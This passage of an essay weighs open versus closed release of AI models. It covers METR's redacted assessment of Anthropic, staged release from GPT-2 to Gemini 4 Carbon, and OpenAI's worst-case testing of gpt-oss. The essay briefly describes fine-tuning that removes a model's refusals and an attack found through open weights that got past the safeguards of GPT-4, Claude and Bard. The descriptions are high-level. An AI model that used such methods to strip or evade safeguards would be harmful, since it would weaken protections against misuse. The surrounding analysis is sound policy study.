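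The first big test of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

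METR could not have answered its question from a release like OLMo's, because weights, data and checkpoints are evidence about a model, and METR was investigating a company. An outsider could likewise study everything on Lebrecht's list of things to open and still not know how quickly a developer expects its next model to arrive, or how much of the work its current models are doing.

However, readers of METR's assessment have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table describing what was missing. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing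 between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review entirely, but it removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review, however, was based only on the company's internal version of the risk report. METR had wider access in the later assessment, so it could learn more, but Anthropic also had more to hide. Evaluators may often face this trade-off between access and disclosure, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

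METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) did not think the company's February risk report "adequately supports its conclusion". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was milder about the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

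In the August case, only readers with inside access could compare Anthropic's public report with the private version and catch the difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company said it was plausible that it had passed that mark, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

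Anthropic's refusal to share the missing evidence has since led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted assessment in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a company with good reason not to publish commercial secrets can still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee will be able to check METR's conclusions against the evidence, but the public still won't.

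## The case for closed or staged release

Just over a week after Ai2 released OLMo, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, urged regulators to stop developers from open-sourcing large language models. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024) quotes him comparing the practice to letting people "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things," he said. Hinton had given up on slowing AI down because he thought the economic incentives were too strong, but he wanted to keep it away from people who would abuse it.

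The nuclear comparison holds only if the model can help someone do serious harm, which is usually the point in dispute. Hinton's remark about fine-tuning is stronger because it applies to any downloadable model.

Some critics of open weights support openness in other areas. Lawrence Lessig co-founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work freely. According to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he thinks it is "obviously fallacious" to argue that open models will be safe because open-source software has been. He was worried about future models and thought the ones available at the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk.

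### What a developer gives up

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out the position in most detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accept that open-sourcing has so far done more good than harm, in both AI and ordinary software, but argue that some future models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They define open-sourcing as publishing a model's weights and architecture, so their objection covers Meta's Llama as much as OLMo.

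Supporters of closed or staged release argue first that nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs a closed model can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can only release a safer version and hope people switch. Many people neglect even ordinary software updates, which usually benefit them. A safety update often removes something the model could do, so some users have a reason to refuse it, and malicious users always have one.

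The developer also can no longer see how people use and retrain the model. If it offers fine-tuning as an online service, it can inspect the examples customers upload, but it can't inspect fine-tuning on a private machine, which may stop the model from refusing harmful requests or give it new abilities. In 2023, Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent this. Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive tampering and to erase risky knowledge from models. CFG, a European think tank, says in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that all these methods still have problems but that it is far too early to dismiss them.

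Released weights also save an attacker the cost of training a model, which is most of the expense. Seger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour.

They worry most about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They said developers should assume the next generation of models might cross the threshold for the most extreme risks, but did not say the models of 2023 had. Their case therefore depends on how capable a particular model is, and gives little reason not to publish a weak one.

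Seger and colleagues give an example of the danger of open weights that can also support Lebrecht's argument. Researchers used the weights of open models to find a way past safeguards, and the same attack worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. But outside researchers found the weakness and made it public, and Lebrecht wanted more people to be able to do that kind of work.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Gemini 4 Carbon

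Staged release means widening access to a model step by step while testing its risks. OpenAI made the idea well known with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In February 2019 it published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it let selected outside researchers study the larger versions, and in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

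In August 2019, before OpenAI had finished its staged release of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model the same size as the full version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. So the delay protected the public only until someone else did the work. Even after the last stage, GPT-2 was not fully open, because OpenAI did not release most of the training data.

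Seger and colleagues recommend staged release partly to test whether a model's weights are safe to release. If a developer has to add many safeguards between stages, it learns that people would misuse the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that waiting delays the benefits, and that the developer may lose customers to competitors unless regulation makes them wait too.

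Google released Gemini 4 Carbon much more quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that when Google announced the model on 28 October 2026, it topped an index of model ability kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but the only outsiders who could use it were selected cybersecurity teams. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind programme, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, hospitals, banks, energy companies and large technology platforms. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that applicants must undergo a background check, only their internal security teams may use the model, Google requires a log of that use, and nobody may pass the access on.

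On 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened Carbon to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). A bank could find some holes in its software in that time, but a hospital would have nowhere near enough time to replace an old system. Google can still cut off a customer who abuses Carbon, because it never released the weights. OpenAI gave up that power over GPT-2 when it released the full model's weights in the last stage.

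### Structured access

Researchers need more than a chat window to study a closed model. Under structured access, a developer gives chosen researchers or auditors controlled access to a model without publishing the weights. METR's review of Anthropic was one version of structured access.

Seger and colleagues propose matching researchers' access to the work they do. People who test a model's abilities can often do so by sending it questions. People who study how to change its behaviour need to fine-tune it, which a developer could allow through a research interface with looser limits than the commercial one. Studying a model's inner workings takes full or nearly full access, which a developer could provide by letting vetted researchers download the weights. But weights shared this way can leak. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a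 week they were widely available online.

Much of the research on Olmo could in principle have happened this way. A developer could let outsiders search its training data for reworded test questions without handing over the data, and could rerun part of the training with suspicious examples removed. But each study would then need the developer's permission and often its staff's time, and a company might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests should decide who gets access. That would make the choice fairer, but it would still exclude graduate students with unusual ideas and no connections.

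### How OpenAI tested its open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Other developers had mostly checked how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried instead to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make the larger gpt-oss model.

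The researchers first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability, which confirms what Seger and colleagues had said about safeguards. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the results with its threshold for "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model below that threshold. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the rest. It was also much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model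 had not reached High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another open model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. The retrained version generally scored highest among the open models, and it beat DeepSeek's R1 by three to five points on a set of outside biology tests. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not greatly advance what open models could already do.

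The comparison was probably unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same hostile training and so underestimated what they could do. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The result will also become outdated quickly. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, and open models have since improved a great deal.

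### Marginal risk in 2026

For its second comparison, OpenAI estimated marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this the standard argument for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They grant that developers can't withdraw open weights or monitor their use. But they argue that closing a model prevents no harm if it only gives people information they could have found with a search engine. They found that most of the earlier misuse studies they reviewed had not made this comparison, so there was too little evidence to establish how large the marginal risk was.

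By 2026 the comparison was easier to make in cybersecurity, and less reassuring. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3, as of October. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag in general ability was about four months from January to May. Its index also puts Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, ahead of o3, the model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with. The index measures general ability, not danger, but it suggests that OpenAI's reassuring result can't be assumed to hold for the newest open models.

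AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open-weight models continued to lag closed ones by four to seven months, people would be able to download a comparable model between August and November. AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

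The US government's testers have also examined Kimi K3, a later model in the Kimi series. NIST (2026) found that, once given a way into a simulated company network, the model completed an entire attack on its own in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done this before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so a well-run company would be a much harder target, though a small company with neglected software might not be.

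The marginal-risk argument therefore still works for a model that is weaker than others people can already download. This is true of fully open models such as Olmo, and publishing another one gives an attacker almost nothing. The argument works much less well for the strongest open-weight model, because similar closed models come with monitoring that it lacks. Risk can also accumulate if every developer compares its model only with the last open release, since each increase can look small while the total grows large. A fixed threshold, like OpenAI's "High", guards against this better.

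### Whether wider expertise helps the defenders

Lebrecht does not deny that people could misuse open models. She told Runtime that the shortage of experts she expected from closed development is also "really dangerous". When people ask what happens if a bad actor gets hold of AI, she said, "we need to develop the expertise to be able to respond".

Seger and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they expect open models to widen the pool of talent available to regulators, universities and auditors as well as to AI companies. But expertise takes years to build, and an attacker can use a model the day it is published.

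Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers when attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, when many people can help to find a fix, and when the fix works and spreads easily. Ordinary software often meets these conditions, since a programmer can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines overnight. Flaws in AI models are harder to fix, and many of the harms happen outside the model, where a better understanding of language models may not help.

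In cybersecurity, how much open models help seems to depend on who is defending. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may well be right, since Hugging Face has many people who know how to use such a model and few hospitals do.

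Lebrecht's argument is weaker for biology. Having more AI experts would not by itself give a country better vaccines or make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that, until such defences exist, releasing models above a certain level of biological skill would cause many deaths in expectation. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is less alarming, pointing out that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. That is a fair point about the typical attacker, but the worry is about the rare one who succeeds, and whether a capable model would make such attackers more common.

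Lebrecht's argument is strongest if experts can learn on models that are not dangerous. The researchers who worked on Olmo learned how to find contaminated tests and trace bad behaviour to training data without needing the strongest model. Some questions do require the most capable models, because certain abilities appear only in them, and structured access suits those questions better than publishing the models.

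### Releasing some parts and not others

Nearly all the objections so far concern weights, while Lebrecht's case rests largely on the other parts of a release, such as the data. People often need a model's data to explain its behaviour, but they don't need it to misuse the model.

The usual compromise is to publish a model's weights without its training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This creates the risk that Seger and colleagues describe while withholding the data, which Lebrecht says researchers need most. Releasing weights alone still has scientific value, since the studies of medical bias and drug names made substantial progress with only the weights.

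A developer could publish the data, code, logs and evaluations of a powerful model while keeping the weights private. Outsiders could then search the data for leaked test questions, copyrighted books or personal information, but they could not study the model's internals or fine-tune it. The developer would also have to withhold the later checkpoints, because the last ones are almost as capable as the finished model.

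The safety gained by withholding only the weights depends on how much it costs to retrain the model. The first OLMo is cheap enough to retrain that withholding its weights would have stopped few determined people. Seger and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million, which excludes nearly everyone. But costs fall, and they cite estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. Few companies are likely to choose this kind of release, because it would also give their recipe to competitors and expose their data to copyright lawyers.

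Training data can be hazardous too. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data it used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological ability. O'Brien and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out dangerous biology more thoroughly before training small models, which then resisted a good deal of later fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge. Outsiders can judge such a filter better if they can see the data that passed through it, but publishing what it removed would let others train models on the dangerous material.

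Evaluations are the easiest part to publish. They let outsiders rerun a developer's tests and, except for questions related to weapons, are of very little use to an attacker. The main drawback is contamination, because published test questions can end up in the training data of later models.

Developers could also publish everything after a delay, once other open models had caught up. Seger and colleagues allow for this, since they expect some models to become safe to release as defences improve. Researchers would get a model some months out of date, and the developer would lose some sales of an old product. Ai2 would not have to delay its models, because anyone can already download stronger ones.
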